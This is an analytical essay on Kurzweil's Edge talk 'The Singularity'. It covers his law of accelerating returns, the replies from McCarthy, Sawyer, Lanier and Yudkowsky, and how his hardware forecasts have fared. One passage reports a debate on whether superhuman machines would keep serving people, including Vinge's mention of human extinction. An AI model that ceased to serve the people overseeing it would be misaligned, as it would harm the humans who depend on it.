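# Ray Kurzweil's Edge talk "The Singularity" (2001): the argument, the replies and the record

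## What Kurzweil argued in the talk

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity* (2001) is a talk about the future of technology, published by the online magazine Edge. In it, Kurzweil, an American inventor, argues that computing power, knowledge of the brain and the miniaturization of machines all grow exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each equal period of time. He predicts that if this growth continues, machines will match human intelligence by about 2030, and people will then put machines in their own brains. Shortly before 2050, at a time he calls the Singularity, technical change will become so fast that it seems to break human history in two.

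Kurzweil had spent most of his career on pattern recognition, the branch of computing for tasks such as reading print and understanding speech. According to MIT News (2001), in *Lemelson-MIT awards go to inventors of magnetic resonance imager, synthesizer*, he founded a company in 1974 that made the first software able to read any typeface. A reading machine for the blind followed in 1976, and the musician Stevie Wonder was its first owner. Kurzweil says in the talk that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for a device that works, so he began building mathematical models of where technology would stand by the time he finished a product. He then published the forecasts in two books, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

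John Brockman, a New York literary agent, edited Edge as a meeting place for scientists and technologists. Contributors responded to one another's pieces in its Reality Club pages, and Kurzweil received two replies there, from the AI pioneer John McCarthy and the journalist Forrest Sawyer.

### The date

Edge's current page dates the talk to 24 March 2001, but most of the other evidence points to a year later. A saved copy of the reply thread, Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), in *The Singularity*, dates the talk and both replies to 25 March 2002. Edge's 2001 archive has no entry for the talk. Its 2002 archive has a Kurzweil entry for 25 March titled "The Intelligent Universe", and another with the same title and summary for 7 November. The title belongs to the November piece, Kurzweil's *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), so the March entry is probably this talk under the wrong name. The biography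 on the talk's page also mentions Kurzweil's $500,000 Lemelson-MIT Prize, which the organisers announced only on 24 April 2001, though an editor could have added that line later.

Kurzweil says in the talk that he is 53. He turned 53 in February 2001 and 54 a year later, so he most likely spoke between those dates and Edge posted the text in March 2002. Deadlines that he counts from the day of the talk are therefore uncertain by about a year, so "within ten years" means by 2011 or 2012.

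### What "singularity" meant

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had used the word "singularity" since 1982 and made the full case at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses the word for one event, the creation of intelligence greater than human. Such an intelligence could design a better one in less time, which could then do the same, so that progress would outpace human understanding. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030. The symposium version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), opens by warning that "the human era will be ended" soon afterwards.

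Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period when progress is so rapid that history appears to rupture. He borrows the term from physics, where a singularity is a point of infinite density that no observer can see into. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange from a month before the Edge posting, the philosopher Max More separated three meanings of the term: a wall beyond which nobody can predict anything, a takeover of progress by self-improving AI, and a surge of very fast but continuous change. Kurzweil sided with the surge, in which the rupture is only apparent. He argued that an exponential curve never reaches infinity, and that people who had merged with their machines could keep up with it.

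This leaves a gap between human-level AI and the Singularity. In an online discussion in June 2002, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2029 and the Singularity in the mid-2040s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked how both dates could hold. Kurzweil answered that the new machines would need time to multiply, improve and combine with other technologies. Days later, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that Kurzweil used Vinge's term without its original meaning, because he treated superhuman machines as just another product that would leave the curve of progress unchanged. The criticism fits Kurzweil's dates better than some of his writing. In his January 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times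 more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, for whom "one year would be like a millennium". That is close to the runaway Vinge described, but Kurzweil's timetable leaves some fifteen years for it to build up.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases all his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology grows exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. The first computer designers drew their circuits with pen and paper, but by 2001 a designer with good software could lay out a far more complex machine in a couple of days. Kurzweil sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he says accelerated in the same way. The first cells and DNA took billions of years to evolve, but once DNA could record what had worked, the animal body plans of the Cambrian period appeared within tens of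 millions of years.

The essay puts this into equations, where V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a speed proportional to V. W therefore grows at a speed proportional to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(kt). He then adds spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially, and assumes that W grows at a speed proportional to N × V. The growth rate of W then rises exponentially, a pattern he calls double exponential.

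The model's result depends on the assumption that new knowledge comes in proportion to V. If it came only in proportion to the square root of V, because the easy ideas are found first, the simpler version of the model would give growth with the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. Kurzweil defends his assumption as cautious, since independent inventions multiply one another's effects. As further support, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

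Five successive methods of building computers, which Kurzweil calls paradigms, produced that record: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Progress in each followed an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and then transistors replaced them. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil adds that smaller transistors also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples in two years, which is a doubling every twelve months. He accepts that the fifth paradigm will end about 12 years after the talk, when transistors are a few atoms wide.

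Kurzweil expects a sixth computing paradigm, massively parallel computing in three dimensions, to replace the flat chips of 2001. His model is the brain, whose signals are ten million times slower than electronics but whose hundred trillion connections all work at once. Within 15 or 20 years, he expects computers to be massively parallel and to follow designs learned from biology.

A familiar objection to such extrapolation is that growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits in a new country multiply exponentially until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil replies in the essay that technology draws on its own accumulated order and on human ingenuity, neither of which runs out in the same way, and that the limits of matter and energy are more than a century away. His evidence that a new paradigm arrives whenever an old one fails is that this has happened four times.

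### The arithmetic of progress

Kurzweil also applies the law to progress as a whole. He says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twentieth century amounted to 25 years of change at the 2001 rate. He predicts that the next 25 years will bring four times as much change as that century did, and that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of change at the 2001 rate.

Kurzweil's figures are larger than his premise implies. If the rate of progress starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, the progress made in T years, counted in years at the starting rate, is (10/ln 2)(2^(T/10) − 1). Twenty-five years therefore bring 14.43 × 4.66, or about 67 years' worth, and a century brings about 14,800. Applied backwards, the same formula gives about 14 years' worth for the twentieth century. The claim of "four times" roughly holds, since 67 is a little under five times 14.

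Kurzweil doesn't show his calculations in the talk. One way to reproduce most of his figures is to apply to each whole decade the rate it reaches only at its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years, the second as 40, and half of the third as another 40, for a total of 100.

| Period | Smooth doubling every decade | Each decade at its closing rate | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th century | 14 years | 20 years | 25 years |
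| 25 years from the talk | 67 years | 100 years | 100 years (four times 25) |
| 21st century | 14,800 years | 20,460 years | 20,000 years |

That method overstates progress, because the rate climbs through each decade. The only figure that fits neither column is the 25 years for the twentieth century, which Kurzweil later lowered to about 20, for example in *Reinventing humanity* (2006). The larger totals may also reflect the speeding up of the doubling itself, which he mentions in the essay. A very slight speeding up would be enough to produce the century's total. In *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a post to a mailing list, Fehlinger (2000) fitted a curve that doubles about every 9.6 years and reached 19,420 years of progress. The same curve gives only 71 years of progress for the first 25 years.

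Jim Fehlinger's more interesting point was about the unit, a "year of progress." If the 40 years after 2000 hold 237 years of progress at the rate of 2000, then the 40 years before 2000 held 237 years of progress at the rate of 1960. Yet people who lived through them did not see all they had hoped for. In a novel written in 1956, Robert Heinlein had household robots on sale by 1970. By Fehlinger's reckoning, some 350 years of progress at the 1956 rate had passed by 2000, and there were still none. Engineers can measure calculations per second for $1,000, but they have no comparable way to measure a "year of progress." The figure of 20,000 years therefore restates the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every ten years and adds no evidence for it.

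### From fast hardware to human-level AI

To compare machines with brains, Kurzweil counts calculations per second. He assumes that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16, or 20 million billion. He says $1,000 will buy that much computing in about twenty years. The curve he fitted to the 49 machines reaches that level around 2023. Around 2049, close to his date for the Singularity, it reaches the point where $1,000 buys as much computing as ten billion human brains. At one doubling a year, an error of a factor of ten in the estimate for the brain would move the date by little more than three years.

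Kurzweil concedes that speed alone gives only "an extremely fast calculator". The disputed part is the software, which he proposes to get by reverse-engineering the brain. Researchers would work out how each region processes information and rebuild its methods in a computer. He points out that scanners are improving exponentially, that researchers already have detailed mathematical models of several dozen brain regions, and that implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease already exchange signals with nervous tissue. In the essay he describes two ways to scan the brain. Researchers could slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every connection, or, by about 2030, send microscopic robots through the blood vessels to scan a living brain from inside. He adds that the design cannot be beyond human engineering, because the genome that builds the brain is small. He expects that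 within 30 years there will be a complete map of the brain, mathematical models of all its regions, and a machine with intelligence comparable to a person's.

Such a machine would still need an education, but Kurzweil thinks it could get through twenty years of schooling in a few weeks or days. It could then copy what it had learned to any number of other computers, which a person who has learned French cannot do for a friend. His example of this copying is his own company's speech recognition. His team spent years training one research computer on thousands of hours of speech, and a customer could download the result in seconds. This is why he expects machines to pass human ability soon after they match it.

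### Merging, and those who decline

Kurzweil expects people to use these technologies mainly on themselves. Billions of nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell, would travel through the capillaries to the brain and exchange signals with neurons. One use is full-immersion virtual reality. The nanobots would replace the signals from the eyes, ears and skin with those of a virtual place, where the user could meet other people or take on another body. People could also broadcast their sensations and feelings for others to experience. The more important use is to extend thought. Nanobots could multiply the brain's hundred trillion connections by a million and let people think faster and download knowledge. He puts the total computing power of machines in 2001 at a millionth of humanity's and expects it to overtake humanity's around 2030, after which most thinking would be non-biological.

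Kurzweil says that some people will refuse to be altered and will hardly notice the Singularity, because machines will look to them like "transcendent servants" that use a tiny fraction of their minds to meet every material and emotional need. Vinge had described nearly the same arrangement in 1993, in which unaltered humans would appear to be "masters of godlike slaves", but he thought it was the most that anyone could hope for and listed human extinction among the alternatives. In the 2002 chat, the science-fiction editor Gardner Dozois asked why such superior beings would bother to serve anyone. Kurzweil replied that they would honour their forebears and want to preserve what people know, at least "for a while", but he gave no mechanism that would make them do so.

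Kurzweil predicts that by 2030 some of the people we meet in virtual reality will be entirely artificial, as complex as humans and as convincing when they say they are angry or happy. He thinks science cannot settle whether they really feel anything, because any consciousness detector would have somebody's philosophy built into it.

Kurzweil expected medicine to advance as quickly. He said doctors would grow young heart cells from a patient's own DNA and send them in through the bloodstream until they had replaced the old ones. By his figures, life expectancy rose by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks a year in the nineteenth and more than a hundred days a year by 2001. He predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so anyone who lived until then would gain time faster than they used it up.

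Kurzweil finds the merger less alarming because of his view of what a person is. He reasons that he cannot be the matter he is made of, because the atoms of his body are replaced within months or years. His pattern lasts, as the shape of the water around a rock in a stream lasts while the water runs through. On this view, a mind could move by stages into new material and lose nothing. In an essay that he set beside a nearly unchanged reprint of the talk, Kurzweil (2020, *Celebrating: 15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*) raised a difficulty by imagining a perfect copy of himself made while he slept. The copy has his pattern, yet he would object to anyone who then proposed to destroy the original. Gradual replacement seems to have the same result as copying him and destroying the original, but ordinary life already replaces the body gradually, and he left this puzzle open.

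### Why nothing would stop it

Kurzweil compares ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. He says no biological technology has been delayed even a week by them. His main reason is that the Singularity is the sum of thousands of small steps, each the next version of some company's product and each sensible by itself, rather than a single project that a government could cancel. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had published a well-known essay in *Wired* arguing that people should give up the most dangerous of these technologies. Kurzweil agrees with Joy about the dangers, including engineered germs in the hands of terrorists, but points out that Sun itself had to keep making more powerful computers to stay in business. He also argues on moral grounds that billions of people suffer from disease and poverty, and that no one will tell cancer patients that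 research has ended because someone might misuse it.

Vinge, too, thought that competition would defeat any ban, but Max More disagreed. More considered the transition likely but not inevitable. He thought it would take hard work and luck, and that a cultural revolt could slow it. Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the trends. Those were outside shocks, however, so his answer does not address a society that deliberately turns against a technology.

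### The dated forecasts

The table lists the deadlines Kurzweil gave in the talk, with a range of years for those he counted from the day he spoke. He gave later dates for two of them in his January 2001 essay, where he predicted that chips would stop shrinking "no later than the year 2019" and that $1,000 would buy brain-equivalent hardware around 2023.

| Forecast | Deadline in the talk | Falls due |
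|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year per year | within 10 years | 2011–2012 |
| Transistors on flat chips can shrink no further | about 12 years | 2013–2014 |
| Massively parallel computers on brain-inspired models | 15 to 20 years | 2016–2022 |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain | about 20 years | 2021–2022 |
| All machines together compute as much as all human brains | around 2030 | about 2030 |
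| Artificial persons as convincing as human ones | by 2030 | 2030 |
| Complete map of the brain, with models of every region | within 30 years | 2031–2032 |
| Human-level AI | within 30 years | 2031–2032 |
| The Singularity | right before mid-century | shortly before 2050 |

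## The replies from McCarthy and Sawyer, and the Edge dispute before them

Edge hosted a longer argument about Kurzweil's ideas before it posted the talk. In the autumn of 2000 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", a set of beliefs he thought common among technologists. He added a postscript about Kurzweil after the two men spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta, and Kurzweil answered in July 2001. Lanier was responding to Kurzweil's books and the Atlanta lecture. The two men disputed whether software can catch up with hardware and whether the exponential trends are real. The Edge talk depends on both claims, although neither man was discussing it.

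### Software and hardware

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that hardware improves exponentially but denied that software does. Indexing the files on his laptop had taken about an hour ten years earlier, but by 2000 it ran overnight on a far faster laptop. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, and with most algorithms, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the time it takes. Lanier also blamed "brittleness". Software breaks before it bends, so programmers spend more and more effort making old pieces of code fit together. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone alive maintaining computers.

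In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) told Lanier to try getting real work done on a fifteen-year-old computer. His best evidence came from his own field, speech recognition. In 1985 a program cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001 a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled every year.

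That estimate roughly matches his account of his own teams, in which three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, the gain is 12 to 16 times, or a doubling every six or seven years. Software would still fall far behind hardware. Over thirty years, a programmer's output would grow 32 times if it doubled every six years, while hardware that doubled every year would improve a billion times.

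Better programming would not be enough, so Kurzweil also planned to copy the methods of the brain, and he complained that Lanier had ignored this plan. He pointed to the researcher Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. A speech recogniser that used Watts's models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not do. Kurzweil added that neural networks and other self-organising programs can grow more complex without becoming brittle, because nobody has to write out their rules.

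Lanier had already questioned that route. In every example he knew of, the part of a system that changes fast can't change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. For the same reason, he doubted that a neural network would grow large enough to rewrite its own operating system.

### Real trends or chosen points

In Atlanta, Kurzweil had shown exponential curves for computing and for the history of life, and labelled them a countdown to the Singularity. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking points that fit. Lanier argued that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, go on to Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He added that even real trends end. In his example, dinosaurs kept getting bigger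 for a while, and a dinosaur who extrapolated would have expected descendants tall enough to touch the moon.

Kurzweil replied that the curves became clearer as he added more points. He asked whether Lanier really thought that some 1901 calculator could offer more speed for the money than a 2001 computer. On dinosaurs, he said that size may or may not help an animal, but more computing for the same money always helps.

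This is a good reply for computing, where anyone can measure another machine and add it to the graph. It doesn't help with the history of life, where somebody has to decide which events count as milestones, and Kurzweil later narrowed his claims for those charts. When the writer Kevin Kelly cited an attempt to extend one of them, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". The chart has a logarithmic time axis, and a straight line on such an axis can't be extended into the future. He said the chart's only point was that evolution and technology had sped up. The dates in the talk therefore depend on the computing curves and his estimates of progress in brain research.

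### McCarthy's four points

Kurzweil's talk drew comments from two people on Edge, compared with thirteen for Lanier's manifesto. One of the two was John McCarthy, who had helped to found the field of artificial intelligence. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1971. The thread survives as Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), in *The Reality Club*, and McCarthy makes four short points in it.

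He agrees with Kurzweil that human-level AI will come and that it will revolutionise society in more complicated ways than anyone has yet worked out. But he objects to putting a date on it, because it needs "fundamental conceptual advances". It might take five years or 500, though he doubts it will take as long as 500. This objection challenges the basis of Kurzweil's forecast, because knowing how fast computers will be in 2030 doesn't tell anyone when AI will arrive if the missing part is an idea.

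McCarthy also says he is disappointed that Kurzweil makes "cheerleading predictions" without working on the technical problems himself. That is a little unfair, since Kurzweil had built and sold four AI businesses and said in his June 2002 chat with Vinge and his own readers that he was developing an automated stock-market fund. He wasn't trying to build a general intelligence, though, which is presumably what McCarthy meant. His predictions could still be right even if he wasn't working on the problems himself.

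Finally, McCarthy argues that progress isn't accelerating. He thinks progress affecting human life was faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. When the nineteenth century began, it took an expedition to cross from the American states to the Pacific, and by 1869 there was a railway. The same century produced the telegraph, anaesthesia, the germ theory of disease, electric light and the car. The twentieth brought antibiotics, television, nuclear energy, computers and the internet, which he thinks had somewhat smaller effects. As a test, he suggests that people would find it much less stressful to go a month without twentieth-century inventions than without nineteenth-century ones. He says only that "this is just how it worked out", and doesn't propose a law of diminishing returns to explain it.

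### How Kurzweil might have answered

Edge's page for the talk lists an answer from Kurzweil to McCarthy, but the surviving copy of the thread doesn't contain it, and several searches haven't found it elsewhere. Kurzweil's other writing from 2001 and 2002 discusses the same subjects, although he did not address it to McCarthy.

Kurzweil thought the brain could supply the missing concepts. Two weeks after McCarthy's reply, he was defending a bet on human-level AI against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agreed with Kapor about the limits of expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from specialists. He expected future machines to copy the brain instead, and to combine many parts that each work by a different method. Copying the brain might spare researchers from inventing a theory of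 intelligence, but they would still have to work out which of its features matter, and that could itself take a conceptual advance.

In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil says that people immersed in a hard problem are often too gloomy about how long it will take to solve. He calls this "engineer's pessimism" and gives the human genome as an example. Biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so they doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. They failed to allow for how much faster sequencing would become. The comparison is imperfect, because the biochemists already had a working method and needed to make it faster, while McCarthy's complaint was that AI had no such method.

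In his January 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth. McCarthy takes the opposite view. Neither gives a measurement to support his position.

### Whether progress has sped up

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about the future of AI are more about the history and future of technological change than about the technologies themselves. That is only partly true of Kurzweil and McCarthy, who also disagree on whether AI lacks key ideas. The historical part of their dispute is easier to test now than it was in 2002, because the 25 years in which Kurzweil predicted four times the progress of the twentieth century end in 2026 or 2027.

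A weakness of McCarthy's list is that it credits each invention to the century that produced it, even if most people got it later. Most American homes in 1900 had neither electric light nor a car. Counting by use would move much of McCarthy's nineteenth-century progress into the twentieth. According to the figures in Kurzweil's talk, life expectancy also rose much faster in the twentieth century.

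Progress also varies a lot between fields. In Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005), the economist John Quiggin wrote that his great-grandfather would have waited about six weeks for a new American book to arrive by steamship. A century later, Quiggin faced the same wait unless he paid for air freight, yet he could download shelves of books in minutes. Kurzweil had told Lanier that transport has levelled off because communication now serves many of the purposes that people used to travel for. He added that "it is specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially. This claim is much narrower than the one in his talk, that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade.

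Economists can't measure progress as a whole, but they can measure output per hour of work, which Kurzweil also used. In the 2001 essay he noted that American output per hour had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and by 2.4% a year after that, and that the rate reached 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He thought an "explosive phase" was beginning, and he predicted that the economy's growth rate would double about every decade. He gave 3.5% a year as the rate policymakers then considered safe. Doubling from there gives 7% by 2011, 14% by 2021 and about 20% by now. The American economy has not grown by 7% or more in any year since the essay.

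The economist Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), found that output per hour grew by about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. His explanation, which resembles McCarthy's, is that electric light, running water and the combustion engine changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. But he places the fastest growth in the middle of the twentieth century, when those inventions reached most households.

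Productivity growth has picked up again lately. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its figure for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* puts growth since the start of 2023 at 2.7% a year. Single-quarter figures, such as Kurzweil's 5.3%, are a poor guide to the trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported an annual rate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, when output per hour was only 1.9% higher than a year before.

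American output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year since 2001, close to its twentieth-century average. At that rate, 25 years produce about a quarter of a century's worth of growth, whereas Kurzweil had predicted four centuries' worth for the same period.

Research on innovation also counts against his model. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In Kurzweil's equations, knowledge grows faster as people put more resources into computing, but chip density kept doubling at the same rate even though the resources put into it rose enormously.

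Productivity figures miss a good deal. Free online maps and encyclopedias barely register in them, and statisticians struggle to put a value on better quality. Kurzweil cites an estimate by the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils that existing goods improve by 1.5% a year, when the official statistics allowed for only 0.5%. But adding the missing percentage point to today's growth gives about 3%, which is far from an explosion. Earlier statistics also missed much of the value of electric light and clean water, so the undercount would have to have grown a lot to hide an acceleration. A more serious problem is that businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the figures to the end of 2025 can't show what recent AI will do to growth.

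McCarthy was right that progress in general had not been accelerating, although it was more likely fastest in the decades after 1920 than in the nineteenth century. Kurzweil was right about computing and communication, but had no good grounds for generalizing from their growth to everything else.

### Sawyer on destiny

In Sawyer and McCarthy, Sawyer objects to Kurzweil's claim that ever-faster progress is the destiny of both humanity and evolution. He calls this closer to religious dogma than to a fact about evolution. He argues that bacteria may well be more successful than people, judged by biomass and the odds of long-term survival. Nobody yet knows whether primate intelligence will last, and Sawyer thinks the environmental damage from human population growth is making that less likely. He also mentions the layer of iridium that marks the end of the Cretaceous, when an asteroid struck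 and most dinosaurs died out. He says what happens next will depend on such shocks and on human decisions, "or lack of them".

Kurzweil had already denied that destiny was a premise of his argument. In the 2001 essay he calls it an observation about the end result, and says his forecasts come from the growth of technology, which economic competition drives. But in the same essay he calls evolution the purpose of life and says that it moves "inexorably toward our conception of God". Sawyer therefore had some reason to hear religion in the talk, although the forecasts about computers do not depend on these ideas.

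Sawyer's point about bacteria damages Kurzweil's wider claim that technology continues an acceleration that began with the first cells. If evolution doesn't favour intelligence, the line from cells to people to computers is one lineage among millions, and Kurzweil chose it because it leads to us. Lanier had made a similar point, siding with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that if evolution has any direction, it is towards greater diversity. In the June 2002 chat, Kurzweil granted that bacteria outweigh humans but insisted that "intelligence will always win out". He also conceded that a total disaster could stop technical progress, though he thought one unlikely.

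### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who also expected superhuman AI, had a different complaint about inevitability. In his June 2002 mailing-list post, written outside Edge, he says that Kurzweil wanted only to convince people that the Singularity would happen, never to influence how it happened. Yudkowsky argues that if Kurzweil admitted that someone's work could make it come sooner or turn out better, Kurzweil would also be admitting that it might come late or go badly. Yudkowsky worked for an institute that hoped to influence the Singularity, so he was hardly neutral. But the talk does call human-level AI an "inevitable end result". Kurzweil had been more cautious with Lanier, telling him that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable.

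Yudkowsky's main objection was that superhuman machines don't change the trend in Kurzweil's forecast. The objection came partly from a conversation at a conference, where he asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up the development of technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil answered that this was "another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course". In Kurzweil's timeline, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain, and about a decade later it buys that of a thousand brains, which is the same yearly doubling as before.

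The answer is less strange than Yudkowsky found it, because under the law of accelerating returns AI might simply be the next tool that keeps the doubling going once human engineers no longer can. But Kurzweil measured the pace of doubling while people were doing the thinking. If a doubling takes a year and all of that year is spent thinking, designers who think a million times faster would need about 32 seconds. If half the year is spent building factories and running tests at the same speed as before, the doubling still takes six months. The curve stays on course only if thinking takes up very little of the year, and Kurzweil doesn't estimate that share in the talk.

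## How the forecasts about computing and machine intelligence have fared

### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, by 2021 or 2022. It did not buy that much then and still doesn't. The size of the shortfall depends on what counts as a calculation, because a chip can do more calculations per second when it uses less precise numbers. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. AI programs once ran mostly on 32-bit numbers and now often use 8 bits or fewer.

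Graphics cards made for video games are among the cheapest sources of raw arithmetic. The table compares Nvidia's RTX 3080, which listed at $699 in 2021, with its RTX 5080, which came out in 2025 at $999. The speeds are Nvidia's peak figures per $1,000 of list price.

| Precision | $1,000 in 2021 | $1,000 at the 2025 list price | Shortfall in 2021 | Shortfall since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.3 × 10^13 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 470 times | 360 times |
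| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 120 times | 90 times |
| 8-bit | 3.4 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 59 times | 44 times |
| 4-bit | 6.8 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^14 | 29 times | 22 times |

The 2021 column is generous because a shortage that year pushed shop prices far above list prices. Adjusting for inflation to 2001 dollars would help Kurzweil, but it would not quite halve the latest shortfalls.

The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more than the precision. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared several estimation methods. One adds up the work of the brain's cells and connections. Another scales up from a part whose job machines can already do, such as the retina. A third starts from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows a computation to use. Carlsmith found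 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. He put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at less than 10%.

Kurzweil's forecast came true early for the bottom of that range. Carlsmith notes that in 2020 a $10,000 data-centre chip ran at about 10^14, or 10^13 per $1,000. The newer graphics card almost reaches 10^15 at 4-bit precision and gets about halfway there at 8-bit. It is more than a hundred times too slow to reach 10^17 at any precision in the table.

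Carlsmith also points out that a machine needs memory as well as speed, because it has to store what it works on. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of memory. Kurzweil's hundred trillion connections, at one byte each, would fill 100 terabytes, about 6,000 times as much, so by that measure nobody is close to selling hardware that matches the brain for $1,000.

Kurzweil's later figures explain most of the miss. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he says the computing a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, whereas in the talk he said it doubled every twelve. Over the twenty years from 2001, that makes 15 doublings instead of 20, a 32-fold difference.

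### Smaller chips and stacked chips

The yearly doubling Kurzweil described in the talk required chips to get faster as well as denser. Chips stopped getting faster around 2005 because they had become too hot. Designers then used the extra transistors to add more processors. The RTX 5080 has more than ten thousand small arithmetic units working in parallel, so Kurzweil was right that computers would be massively parallel by 2016 to 2022.

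Kurzweil's talk predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in 2013 or 2014, which was too early. Flat transistors did reach their limits at about that time, and in 2012 Intel began selling chips whose transistors stand up from the surface like fins, but transistors kept getting smaller. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of what it calls 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. Such names no longer describe any real dimension, and neighbouring transistors on these chips are still well over a hundred atoms apart.

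Three-dimensional chips, Kurzweil's sixth paradigm, have so far added to flat integrated circuits, his fifth, without replacing them. They arrived first in memory. Makers of flash storage started stacking memory cells in 2013 and now build them more than 200 layers high. AI processors depend on stacks of memory chips placed beside them, and *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats the supply of these stacks as the bottleneck in making AI hardware. The processors themselves are still mostly flat, partly because heat can't easily escape from the middle of a stack.

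### The crossover point

Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations per second and that all machines in 2001 performed a millionth of that, or 10^20. Machines needed 20 doublings to close that gap, so to catch up by 2030, their total had to double about every 17 months. At the talk's rate of one doubling a year, they would have caught up in 2021. Total computing should grow even faster than computing per dollar, since people also spend more on it each year, so 2030 was later than Kurzweil's premises implied.

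But his starting figure was too high. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, estimated the capacity of the world's computers, including the chips inside cars and appliances, at 1.8 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. Capacity therefore doubled every twelve and a half months, almost exactly the pace in the talk, but it reached 10^20 instructions per second around 2006, about five years after Kurzweil said it had. An instruction isn't quite the same as a calculation, and the inventory leaves out some embedded chips, but these differences would have to be very large to explain a nearly thirtyfold gap. General-purpose computers were a small part of the total. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, put them at 6.4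 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, which they compare to the nerve impulses of 64 people.

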